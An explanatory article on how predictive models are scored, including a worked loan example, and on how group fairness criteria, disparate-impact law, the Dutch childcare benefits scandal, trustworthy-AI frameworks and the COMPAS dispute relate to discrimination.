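# Discrimination by predictive models, AI trustworthiness and the limits of accuracy as a test

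## How predictive models are scored and what counts as discrimination

A predictive model is a statistical rule that takes facts about a person and estimates something not yet known about them. A bank uses one to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a court to predict whether a defendant will return for trial. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) also lists hiring, online advertising, child maltreatment screening and welfare eligibility among the uses. People who buy or build these models usually ask first how often they are right, but accuracy alone doesn't show who bears the mistakes. A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still reject creditworthy people in one at almost three times the rate in the other. Whether that amounts to discrimination depends partly on arithmetic and partly on law and morals. The arithmetic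 comes first because the legal and moral arguments rely on the same few rates.

### From a score to a decision

A model of this kind seldom answers yes or no. It extracts from past cases the combinations of features that went along with default, and it then gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, which the lender usually reads as the probability of default. To get a decision out of a score, somebody has to choose a threshold. With $s_i$ for the score of applicant $i$ and $t$ for the threshold, the lender flags the applicant, and refuses the loan, when

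$$s_i > t.$$

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) uses a single threshold like this as its basic setting.

The threshold depends on a judgment about which mistake is worse. Suppose that refusing a person who would have repaid costs $c_{FP}$, and lending to a person who defaults costs $c_{FN}$. Flagging an applicant with score $s$ then has an expected cost of $(1-s)\,c_{FP}$, and not flagging has an expected cost of $s\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice whenever

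$$s > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 1/2. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, works through this case. In medicine the two are almost never equally harmful. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that doctors who use this threshold accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one on a real cancer. When asked, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which means they would accept up to nineteen unnecessary operations per cancer at 5% and up to one and a half at 40%. Two hospitals that chose different thresholds could therefore have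 very different error rates with the same model and the same patients.

### A loan example with two groups

In a hypothetical example, a lender gives each loan applicant a score of either 0.2 or 0.8. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B, with 1,000 people in each. In both groups, 80% of the people who score 0.8 default, as do 20% of those who score 0.2. The score is 0.8 for 600 people in A and 300 in B. The lender sets the threshold at 0.5, so it flags everyone who scores 0.8. The example also assumes that we know whether each applicant would have defaulted if given the loan, which a real lender cannot observe for the people it refuses.

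Each applicant now falls into one of four cells in a table that statisticians call a confusion matrix. "Positive" means a predicted default.

| Cell | What happened | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive (TP) | flagged, defaults | 480 | 240 |
| False positive (FP) | flagged, would have repaid | 120 | 60 |
| False negative (FN) | not flagged, defaults | 80 | 140 |
| True negative (TN) | not flagged, repays | 320 | 560 |

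The word "positive" causes confusion in this field because papers define it differently. A false positive here is a creditworthy person whom the lender turns away. Mitchell and colleagues code repayment and a granted loan as 1, so their false positive is a loan to somebody who defaults. Anyone comparing two papers on credit has to check which definition each one uses.

The standard measures are ratios of these cells, with $N$ for the number of people in the group.

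| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / N | 56% | 38% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 27.3% | 9.7% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 14.3% | 36.8% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, and its positive predictive value, the share of flags that turn out to be right, is also the same. But the lender refuses a larger share of the applicants who would have repaid in group A (120 of 440) than in group B (60 of 620). In group B, the model misses a larger share of the people who go on to default (140 of 380, compared with 80 of 560 in A). Those missed defaulters in B get their loans, but a loan that someone cannot repay may damage their credit record.

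The model predicts no worse in A. Twice as many people there score 0.8, so a flag that is wrong one time in five produces twice as many wrongful refusals, and these come from a smaller group of people who would have repaid. The University of Toronto lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning* give a similar example for bail. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other are in a high-risk bucket, and a flag is right 80% of the time in both, the false positive rates are 25% and 18.2% respectively.

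The measures give different results because each is calculated over a different group of people. Positive predictive value is the share of people the model flags who turn out to have the outcome. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. Van Calster and colleagues regard positive predictive value as more useful in a clinic, because nobody knows the outcome at the time of the prediction. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that grouping people by outcome, as the two error rates do, comes closer to the perspective of the people the model is used to judge. Each view seems right for its own case. Researchers have turned most of these rates into fairness criteria by requiring them to be equal across groups.

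Another weakness of accuracy, unrelated to groups, is that it depends heavily on the base rate. A rule that predicts that nobody will have a fatal traffic accident will be right about nearly everyone, as *Classification* observes, but it is worthless for assessing risk. In group B, a lender that flagged nobody would be 62% accurate.

### Measures of the score itself

Apart from the base rate, everything in the second table depends on the threshold. Three other measures go straight to the score.

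Calibration asks whether the score works as a probability. A score $S$ is calibrated for an outcome $Y$ (1 for default, 0 for repayment) if, for every value $s$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s) = s.$$

In the loan example this holds in each group separately. At the higher score, 480 of 600 people in one group and 240 of 300 in the other default. At the lower score, 80 of 400 and 140 of 700 do. This property describes everyone who receives a given score, taken together, and *Classification* warns against reading the score as the probability for one individual. Some people who score 0.8 may be almost certain to default and others quite unlikely to, but the model's inputs don't distinguish them.

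The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. A person who scores 0.8 contributes $0.2^2$ if they default and $0.8^2$ if they repay, which averages to $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. People at 0.2 contribute the same by symmetry, so both groups have a Brier score of 0.16. For comparison, a model that gave everyone in the group its base rate $p$ would have a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.246 in A and 0.236 in B. The same 0.16 is therefore a slightly bigger improvement in A.

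AUC, short for the area under the ROC curve, measures ranking. The curve plots the share of defaulters whom the lender catches against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{default}} > s_{\text{repay}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{default}} = s_{\text{repay}}).$$

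Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is 0.79 for group A and 0.77 for group B. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, although a woman almost certain to have cancer would then appear to need no major surgery.

The model has the same accuracy, positive predictive value, calibration and Brier score for both groups, and a similar AUC, but its false positive rates differ by a factor of 2.8.

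### Three meanings of "bias"

People call that difference "bias", but they use the same word for at least two other things.

In statistics, bias is systematic error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a 2022 publication on bias in AI, distinguishes it from random error, which balances out on average. A system is biased in this sense when it is inaccurate in a consistent direction. The error can come from an unrepresentative sample or from bad measurement. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of lending to immigrant communities, which have historically done more of their borrowing informally. A credit history that counts only loans from formal banks will understate how reliably their members repay.

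Data can also be representative and correct but still record an injustice, which Mitchell and colleagues call societal bias. In their example, even perfectly measured crime rates would reflect how a society has chosen to define crime. Arrests, the usual proxy for crime, add errors of their own. NIST describes a closely related problem, systemic bias, which can arise without conscious prejudice when a majority follows existing rules. A larger sample does not correct these biases, and there may be no technical remedy.

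In the popular press, a "biased" model usually means one that performs worse, without justification, for a disadvantaged group. The term in this sense describes the model's results, so it can apply whether or not the data contain an error.

The loan example separates statistical bias, unequal results and societal bias fairly well. The score is calibrated in both groups, so it shows no statistical bias that calibration can detect. Its wrongful refusals fall mainly on group A, so its results are unequal. The table can't show whether societal bias is present, since the base rates of 56% and 38% might come from lower wages in A, worse loan terms that made default more likely, or something nobody would object to.

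### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law instead distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favorably than others in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a rule that is neutral on its face but disproportionately burdens one protected group. Refusing members of A at a score of 0.6 but members of B only at 0.9 would be disparate treatment. The lender's single threshold of 0.5 gives applicants with equal scores the same decision, but it approves 40% of A and 70% of B, and a challenge to it would have to rest on disparate impact.

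There is no settled threshold for how large a gap has to be. NIST notes that in employment, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If that rule applied to the loans, the ratio of 40 to 70, or 57%, would be well below the 80% threshold. Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap, and federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must show that the gap is practically as well as statistically significant.

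In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) traced the tension between the two doctrines to a conflict between two theories of the law's purpose. One theory, anticlassification, holds that decision-makers should not sort people by group. The other, antisubordination, holds that the law should undo practices that keep some groups in a lower position, even when those practices don't sort people by group.

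In lending, that conflict is now in litigation. Since 1977, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had recognized disparate impact as the "effects test". On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule that removed the test and declared that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the rule on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent them. Disparate impact still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act and under some state laws, so Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026)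 expects the rule to mainly affect credit cards, car finance and personal loans.

### Why deleting the group column is not enough

Leaving group membership out of a model is one way to avoid treating people differently by group, but it does little about unequal results. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness. In the loan example, the lender could have computed the score from credit history alone, and every number in both tables would be the same. Deleting the group column would mainly stop the lender from drawing up the tables, which require that data.

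Deleting the protected characteristic also fails to remove the information, because other features carry it. A feature that correlates with a protected characteristic is called a proxy. Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, uses the example of ZIP code, since where people live often tracks race. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses names on résumés, which reveal gender. A large number of weak proxies is a harder problem than one strong proxy, which is easy to drop. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in two equally large groups, with the averages only a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Guessing a person's group from that feature succeeds 54% of the time. With $k$ independent features of the same kind, the best guess succeeds with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{k})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 84% for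 a hundred features and 98% for four hundred, and a browsing history easily contains that many. *Classification* concludes that a model trained on such data without the group column will use the other features to make essentially the same predictions, because doing so improves accuracy.

Leaving sex out of a model can also do harm. In data on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, women reoffend less often than men with the same score. According to the University of Toronto notes, a sex-blind score therefore overstates a woman's risk, and a judge who relies on it for bail will treat her more harshly than her risk warrants.

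Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes complying with both doctrines as a paradox, because avoiding disparate treatment means not considering the protected attribute and avoiding disparate impact means considering it. Cofone proposes altering the training data before the model is trained, instead of blocking the attribute or passively letting it in. The Mortgage Bankers Association raised the same conflict in September 2026, when it asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reported the association's argument that the state is pushing lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

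## How discrimination became a reason to test whether AI can be trusted

Discrimination law applies to whoever makes a decision, such as a lender or an employer. Over the past decade, researchers and governments have also come to treat discrimination as a defect in the AI system behind the decision. They say a system needs fairness, accuracy, security and several other properties before anyone should rely on it. A system with all of these properties is usually called "trustworthy AI". The best-known European example of a system that lacked these properties is one used by the Dutch tax authority, although the model was only part of what went wrong there.

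### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state covers part of what working or studying parents spend on childcare, from a third for high-income families to 96% for some low-income ones. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents sometimes have to repay money. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, adopted an algorithm called the risk classification model to pick out applications that might contain errors or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, drawing mostly on an investigation by the Dutch privacy regulator.

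The tax authority developed the model by comparing past applications that it had classified as correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application a risk score by adding up points on several dozen weighted risk factors. Low-scoring applications were approved automatically. A civil servant manually reviewed the highest-scoring ones, without being given an explanation of the score. One risk factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship scored higher. The government told Amnesty that this did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept because the answer changed the score. In US legal terms, using citizenship as an input in this way would be disparate treatment.

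The tax authority immediately suspended payments to the families it selected for their high scores. The reviewer could then label a parent a fraudster however small the error. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything it had paid. Parents with the fraud label who owed more than €3,000 automatically received a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and lost the right to repay in installments. Poorer families often owed the most because they had received the most. When parents asked what they had done wrong, the tax authority consistently refused to explain. It also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave officials a reason to reclaim money whether or not an accusation was correct. Some families lost their homes or broke up. The scandal became public in 2018, and the cabinet resigned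 over it in January 2021.

The best figures on who was affected by these practices come from the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens. Its 2022 report, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, compared people of foreign and Dutch origin among everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 and in 2018. Anyone with a foreign nationality, including dual nationals, counted as being of foreign origin, as did anyone who had moved to the Netherlands after 1989. The table shows how many times as often each practice affected people of foreign origin as people of Dutch origin.

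| Practice | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection for receiving a high benefit ("high benefit, high risk") | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Investigation for suspected organized fraud | 16.10 | ended in 2018 |
| Checks before the final award | 1.6 | 1.19 |
| The "intent or gross negligence" label | 6.99 | 5.08 |

The largest gap came from the fraud investigations, not the model. Officials regularly looked up people's nationality themselves during these investigations. In one case that Amnesty describes, an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The "high benefit" rule selected people by the size of their benefit, without reference to origin, but it still selected people of foreign origin more than five times as often in 2014. Income is a likely explanation, since poorer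 families receive larger benefits.

These are ratios of selection rates, so they don't show how often the flags were wrong in each group. To compare false positive rates, an investigator would have to know which applications really contained errors. The tax authority's past classifications are poor evidence of that, and the authority had also used them to build the model.

A discrimination case under Dutch law does not require error rates. The College's full report, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, explains that a considerably higher rate in one group creates a presumption of indirect discrimination, as does a smaller gap that persists. The tax authority must then show that it did not break equal-treatment law, for example by justifying the practice. The College classed the gap as discrimination by race, whereas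 the privacy regulator, applying data protection law, had found discrimination by nationality but not by race.

The regulator had published its findings in July 2020, after the tax authority stopped using the risk model in 2019. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said in a statement that the whole system "was set up and used in a discriminatory manner" (the news agency AP, 2020). The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing applicants' dual nationality (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). A second fine, of €3.7 million, concerned a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people (AP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022).

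After tolerating false accusations against families, the government may have tolerated wrongful payments when compensating them. It has paid €30,000 or more to each of 44,000 people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. Officials had records that could have helped distinguish victims from other recipients, but the sources say the responsible politicians blocked the use of those records because they feared another accusation of treating citizens unfairly. The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure, but said it could draw no firm conclusion without reassessing every file.

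Many families are still waiting. The foundation handling many of the claims for additional damages completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 to keep the government's end-of-2027 target within reach, according to ANP's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In a judgment published on November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have since put parliamentary questions about the ruling to the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

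Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, which seems right. Removing the citizenship question would have ended one clear form of discrimination, but it would not have helped a Dutch parent who forgot a signature. The tax authority used the model's results in a way that would have ruined families even if the model had found missing signatures with perfect accuracy.

### Where the founding documents put accuracy and fairness

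The movement for trustworthy AI began before the privacy regulator reported on the use of nationality in the Dutch case. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the document that did most to spread the term in Europe, in April 2019, more than a year before the regulator's report. The prominent examples at the time were American: the dispute over racial bias in COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and Gender Shades, a 2018 study of face analysis software.

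The expert group started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It derived seven requirements from them, one of which is "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". Accuracy is part of another, "technical robustness and safety", rather than a requirement of its own.

In two 2021 surveys, computer scientists included fairness among the properties of a trustworthy system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, separated technical properties, such as accuracy, robustness and explainability, from social ones, such as fairness, obeying the law and protecting the environment. They called accuracy the first and most basic motivation for building a system. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in a survey also titled *Trustworthy AI*, treated accuracy as a starting point that the field had to move beyond. They wrote that practitioners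 had traditionally used it as their main measure, but that it was "far from sufficient" as a sign of trustworthiness. They listed fairness as an ethical requirement, along with privacy and accountability.

The US standards institute NIST published its own list in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The last of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI is "fair with harmful bias managed". The wording is cautious because NIST holds that a system can still be unfair after its harmful biases are reduced, for instance if people with disabilities cannot use it. A later review, *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), lists six requirements and also distinguishes reducing bias from being fair.

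| Document | Place of accuracy | Place of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | A requirement of its own |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | A technical property | A social property |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | The traditional measure, insufficient alone | An ethical requirement |
| NIST, 2023 | Part of "valid and reliable", the base for the rest | A characteristic of its own |
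| Kowald and colleagues, 2024 | "Robustness and accuracy" | "Fairness and non-discrimination" |

According to all five, high accuracy does not guarantee fairness. They agree less about how much accuracy matters. NIST considers validity and reliability necessary for trustworthiness, so by its standard an inaccurate system cannot be trustworthy, even if its errors are spread evenly across groups.

The NIST list also separates accuracy from fairness less firmly than its headings suggest. Under accuracy, NIST asks for measures such as false positive and false negative rates, and says testers may break results down by segments of the data. A tester who did both with the hypothetical lender's model would find its unequal rates of wrongful refusal without using the guidance on fairness. But the breakdown is optional, and NIST sets no limit on how large a difference is acceptable, leaving the choice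 of metrics and thresholds to human judgment.

### Discrimination and the rival motives

The surveys present discrimination as one of several reasons for the shift. Liu and colleagues begin with attacks on self-driving cars, in which somebody alters a road sign so that the car's software misreads it. They then discuss bias, followed by privacy, where their example is hackers reconstructing fingerprints from a model's internal data. Li and colleagues list the same three problems in the same order in their summary, and their introduction mentions biased hiring and lending alongside loss of life. Kowald and colleagues do begin with biased recruitment, but go on to the Equifax data breach and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Li and colleagues also treat opacity as a separate problem, because bank executives need to find defects in a credit model and applicants want to know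 why it turned them down.

There was also a commercial motive. Liu and colleagues describe concerns about trustworthiness as a huge obstacle to wider adoption of AI and to the economic value it could create. A company worried about adoption would want customers to trust its product, but it would care whether the product deserved that trust mainly to the extent that customers could find out.

The order in which a survey lists its motives is weak evidence of which one dominated, and counts of papers are only a little better. Of the 183 publications that Kowald and colleagues discuss, 35 concern fairness, compared with 47 on transparency and explainability, 37 on privacy and security, and 21 on robustness and accuracy. These counts partly reflect how the reviewers searched, but they give no reason to think that fairness was the dominant concern.

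Discrimination better explains the narrower question of why people stopped accepting overall accuracy as a summary of a system's quality. Testers can detect the drop in accuracy caused by altered road signs by measuring accuracy on such signs. A data leak has little to do with whether predictions are correct. But a model can have excellent average accuracy on ordinary data and still make more errors for some groups than for others. It can also make rare fatal errors, as the Uber crash suggests, so safety concerns are probably part of the answer too.

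*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reviews how researchers used the concept at the two main conferences on AI ethics, AIES and FAccT. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues searched the proceedings from 2018 to 2025 for papers containing the word "trustworthiness", screened 235 and kept the 43 that defined, measured or otherwise contributed to understanding it. They coded the values each paper meant to promote, and the most common were transparency (26 papers), fairness (19) and accountability (12). Only three papers gave accuracy as a reason for studying trustworthiness. Only three included safety as a dimension of it, although official definitions treat safety as central.

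Their main finding is that this research emphasizes technical precision at the expense of social and ethical considerations. Only 9 of the 43 papers explicitly described how they verified or validated what they measured. The reviewers also list fairness, along with reliability and robustness, among the technical attributes that get the most attention. In 2021 the surveys had classed it as a social or ethical requirement. A plausible explanation is that fairness began to look like another engineering target once researchers made it measurable by defining it as equal rates across groups.

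The search undercounts the conference's research on discrimination because many papers that audit an algorithm for discrimination mention trustworthiness only in passing, as the reviewers acknowledge, and others never use the word.

Mehrotra and colleagues also complain that researchers confuse trust with trustworthiness. Questionnaires and records of how often people follow a system's advice measure trust, which is a state of mind. One experiment in the review followed 300 participants as their trust in an AI assistant grew, eroded and recovered. Suppose researchers in a similar experiment told some participants that the assistant made more errors about one group. A drop in their trust would show that they cared about the disparity, but not that the assistant had become less trustworthy, because everyone would be using the same assistant. If their trust did not drop, that wouldn't excuse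 the disparity.

### Does fairness belong to trustworthiness at all?

NIST treats fairness as a component of trustworthiness. It considers trustworthiness only as strong as its weakest characteristic, so high accuracy cannot make up for discrimination. This fits the situation of a person the system judges, who has no reason to rely on it if its mistakes are mainly about people like them. But trustworthiness is hard to measure because, as Mehrotra and colleagues point out, there is no correct answer to how much a given performance or explainability score should count towards it. NIST's rule avoids adding the scores together, but somebody still has to decide the minimum acceptable score for each characteristic.

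Another view, which some philosophers have worked out formally, reserves "trustworthy" for competence at a task. We call a thermometer trustworthy if it gives the right temperature, and whether a school should send home every child with a fever is a separate question. By this standard, the hypothetical lender's model could be equally trustworthy for groups A and B, since it is calibrated in both and has the same Brier score for each. Its wrongful refusals would then be an objection to the lending policy rather than the model. This view makes it clearer what needs fixing. The citizenship question in the Dutch model was wrong however well the model found applications that resembled past errors.

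That argument depends on how we describe the task. Citizenship was just another input that might help if the task was to find applications that resembled past errors, but a model that gave points for it failed if the task was to select applications for review without discriminating. So values still enter the competence view when somebody specifies the task, and Mehrotra and colleagues found that researchers seldom examine who gets to set the criteria.

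The philosopher Mark Ryan rejected the premise of both views in a 2020 article, *In AI We Trust*. Ryan distinguishes trust from reliance. We can rely on a machine because it has performed well before. Trust, on the accounts Ryan considers most faithful to the word, also requires the other party to have goodwill toward us or to be answerable for letting us down. A machine has no feelings and cannot bear responsibility, so the proper objects of trust and blame are the people and organizations that build and use AI.

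The Dutch case fits this well, since the parents had trusted a tax office and most could not have known that a risk model existed. The objection also has force against research that borrows its definition from organizational psychology, where a trustworthy colleague has ability, benevolence and integrity. Software can have ability in a fairly literal sense, but it is much less clear what benevolence or integrity would mean for it. Ryan's argument is weaker against a definition of trustworthiness as whatever justifies relying on a system, because someone who accepts the argument can call that property reliability and run the same tests.

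In practice, all three views are compatible with measuring errors by group, but they differ over what a certificate should mean. If "trustworthy" means competent, a discriminatory system can earn the label, and a city council that buys it assuming the label covers fairness will have made a serious mistake.

### From lists of properties to rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats accuracy and fairness separately. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. It also allows them, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. This partly solves the problem that nobody can compare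 results across groups without knowing who belongs to each one. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions for use, but it does not require the same accuracy or error rates for every group.

Under the act as adopted, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as credit and benefits, they would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

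The act also falls short of what Amnesty International asked of the Dutch government, which included an end to black-box systems in high-risk settings such as welfare fraud detection. According to a legal analysis of the 2021 draft, summarized by Mehrotra and colleagues, the act neither bans such systems nor requires them to be explainable, and instead relies on transparency and human oversight. The Dutch case gives reason to doubt that kind of oversight, because a civil servant reviewed every high-scoring application without knowing the reason for the score. In January 2025 the Dutch human rights institute issued a new framework for assessing risk profiling, as the interior minister told parliament in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Racisme en Discriminatie* (2025).

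In the United States, federal policy has moved the other way. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to revise its framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In July 2026 NIST's website still carried the 2023 text, with fairness on the list, under a notice that it was being revised. The plan's wording does not mention bias or discrimination, so how much of the fairness characteristic remains will depend on how broadly NIST interprets that wording. The sentence that introduces fairness as a concern for "equality and equity" seems at risk of removal. The advice to measure false positive and false negative rates, and to consider breaking results down, is in the chapter on accuracy and could remain even if the fairness chapter is removed.

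## Equal selection, equal error rates and equal calibration

Breaking a model's results down by group produces several pairs of numbers, and someone has to decide which pairs should match. Researchers have proposed many answers, most of which belong to three families. Equal selection compares the share of each group that the model flags. Equal error rates compare how often the model is wrong about people in each group who have the same outcome. Equal calibration compares how often people in each group with the same score turn out to have the predicted outcome. The hypothetical lender meets the calibration standard and fails the other two.

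### The definitions

Let $G$ be a person's group and $D$ the decision (1 for a flag). As before, $Y$ is the outcome and $S$ the score. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same". *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) defines all three families in terms of independence, as most of the field does.

| Family | Statement | In plain words |
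|---|---|---|
| Independence | $D \perp G$ | The lender flags the same share of each group |
| Separation | $D \perp G \mid Y$ | Among people who would default, the lender flags the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would repay |
| Sufficiency | $Y \perp G \mid S$ | Among people with the same score, the same share of each group defaults |

Independence is the requirement of equal selection rates, or demographic parity:

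$$P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B).$$

The lender flags 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so it fails independence. Benítez-Peña and colleagues call this the most widely adopted of the three criteria. A practical advantage is that a tester can check it without knowing anybody's outcome. But a lender with perfect foresight would also fail, because it would flag exactly the people who default, who are 56% of A and 38% of B.

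Separation takes the outcome into account. For a yes-or-no decision, it requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, together called equalized odds. The lender fails on both because each rate differs between A and B. Applied to the score instead of the decision, separation requires equal error rates at every possible threshold. A weaker version, called balance, compares only average scores. The lender fails this too, since defaulters average 0.71 in A and 0.58 in B, and repayers average 0.36 in A and 0.26 in B. According to Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, the moral idea behind both versions is that people who are alike in the respect that matters should be treated alike.

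Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They also proposed a looser criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, where "positive" means the good outcome, such as repaying. For the lender, equal opportunity compares the shares of creditworthy people who get a loan, which are 73% in A and 90% in B. This is equivalent to comparing false positive rates when "positive" means default. The criterion does not limit mistakes about people who would default. A lender would satisfy it by approving everyone in A and exactly the creditworthy people in B, even though 560 people in A would get loans they could not repay.

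Sufficiency requires a score to carry the same information in both groups. Calibration within groups adds that the score must be the right number:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\, G=B) = s.$$

The lender's score satisfies sufficiency and is calibrated. If the lender relabeled every 0.8 as 0.9, the score would still satisfy sufficiency but would no longer be calibrated. Elzayn and Goldin point out that if equal scores meant different risks in the two groups, a lender who could see the group would have an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently.

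A score can be calibrated in both groups without giving them equal positive predictive value, also called predictive parity. Positive predictive value pools everybody above the threshold, so it also depends on how far above it they score. The two criteria agree in the loan example only because a single score lies above the threshold. Suppose that half of the 300 flagged people in B had instead scored 0.6 and the other half 0.8, and that both scores were accurate. Then 210 of them would default, so positive predictive value would be 70% in B and 80% in A.

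### Earlier definitions from educational testing

Much of this repeats a debate about school and employment tests. In 1968 Anne Cleary called a test biased against a group if its members consistently did better afterwards than their scores predicted, which is close to a failure of calibration. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that the share of each group that passes should be in proportion to the share that would succeed. The lender approves 40% of A, where 44% would repay, and 70% of B, where 62% would, which violates Thorndike's rule but not Cleary's. Also in 1971, Richard Darlington compared several such definitions and showed that they generally conflict. Smola and Smola consider the debate still unresolved about sixty years later.

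### The COMPAS dispute

The debate became famous because of COMPAS, a tool that Northpointe sold to courts across the United States. It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire that does not ask about race. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters reached that conclusion.

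The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75%. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. To compare error rates, they removed people without two years of records, which left 7,214. They treated any score of 5 or more as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies.

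ProPublica's counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black people almost twice as often as white people. Among those who were arrested again, it had failed to flag white people far more often than Black people. In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, ProPublica also found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

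Northpointe replied in July with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, as the row for positive predictive value shows. In a separate rejoinder, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp found that roughly the same share of Black and white defendants reoffended at each score. People usually call this result calibration, but strictly speaking it is sufficiency, because a COMPAS score of 7 does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending.

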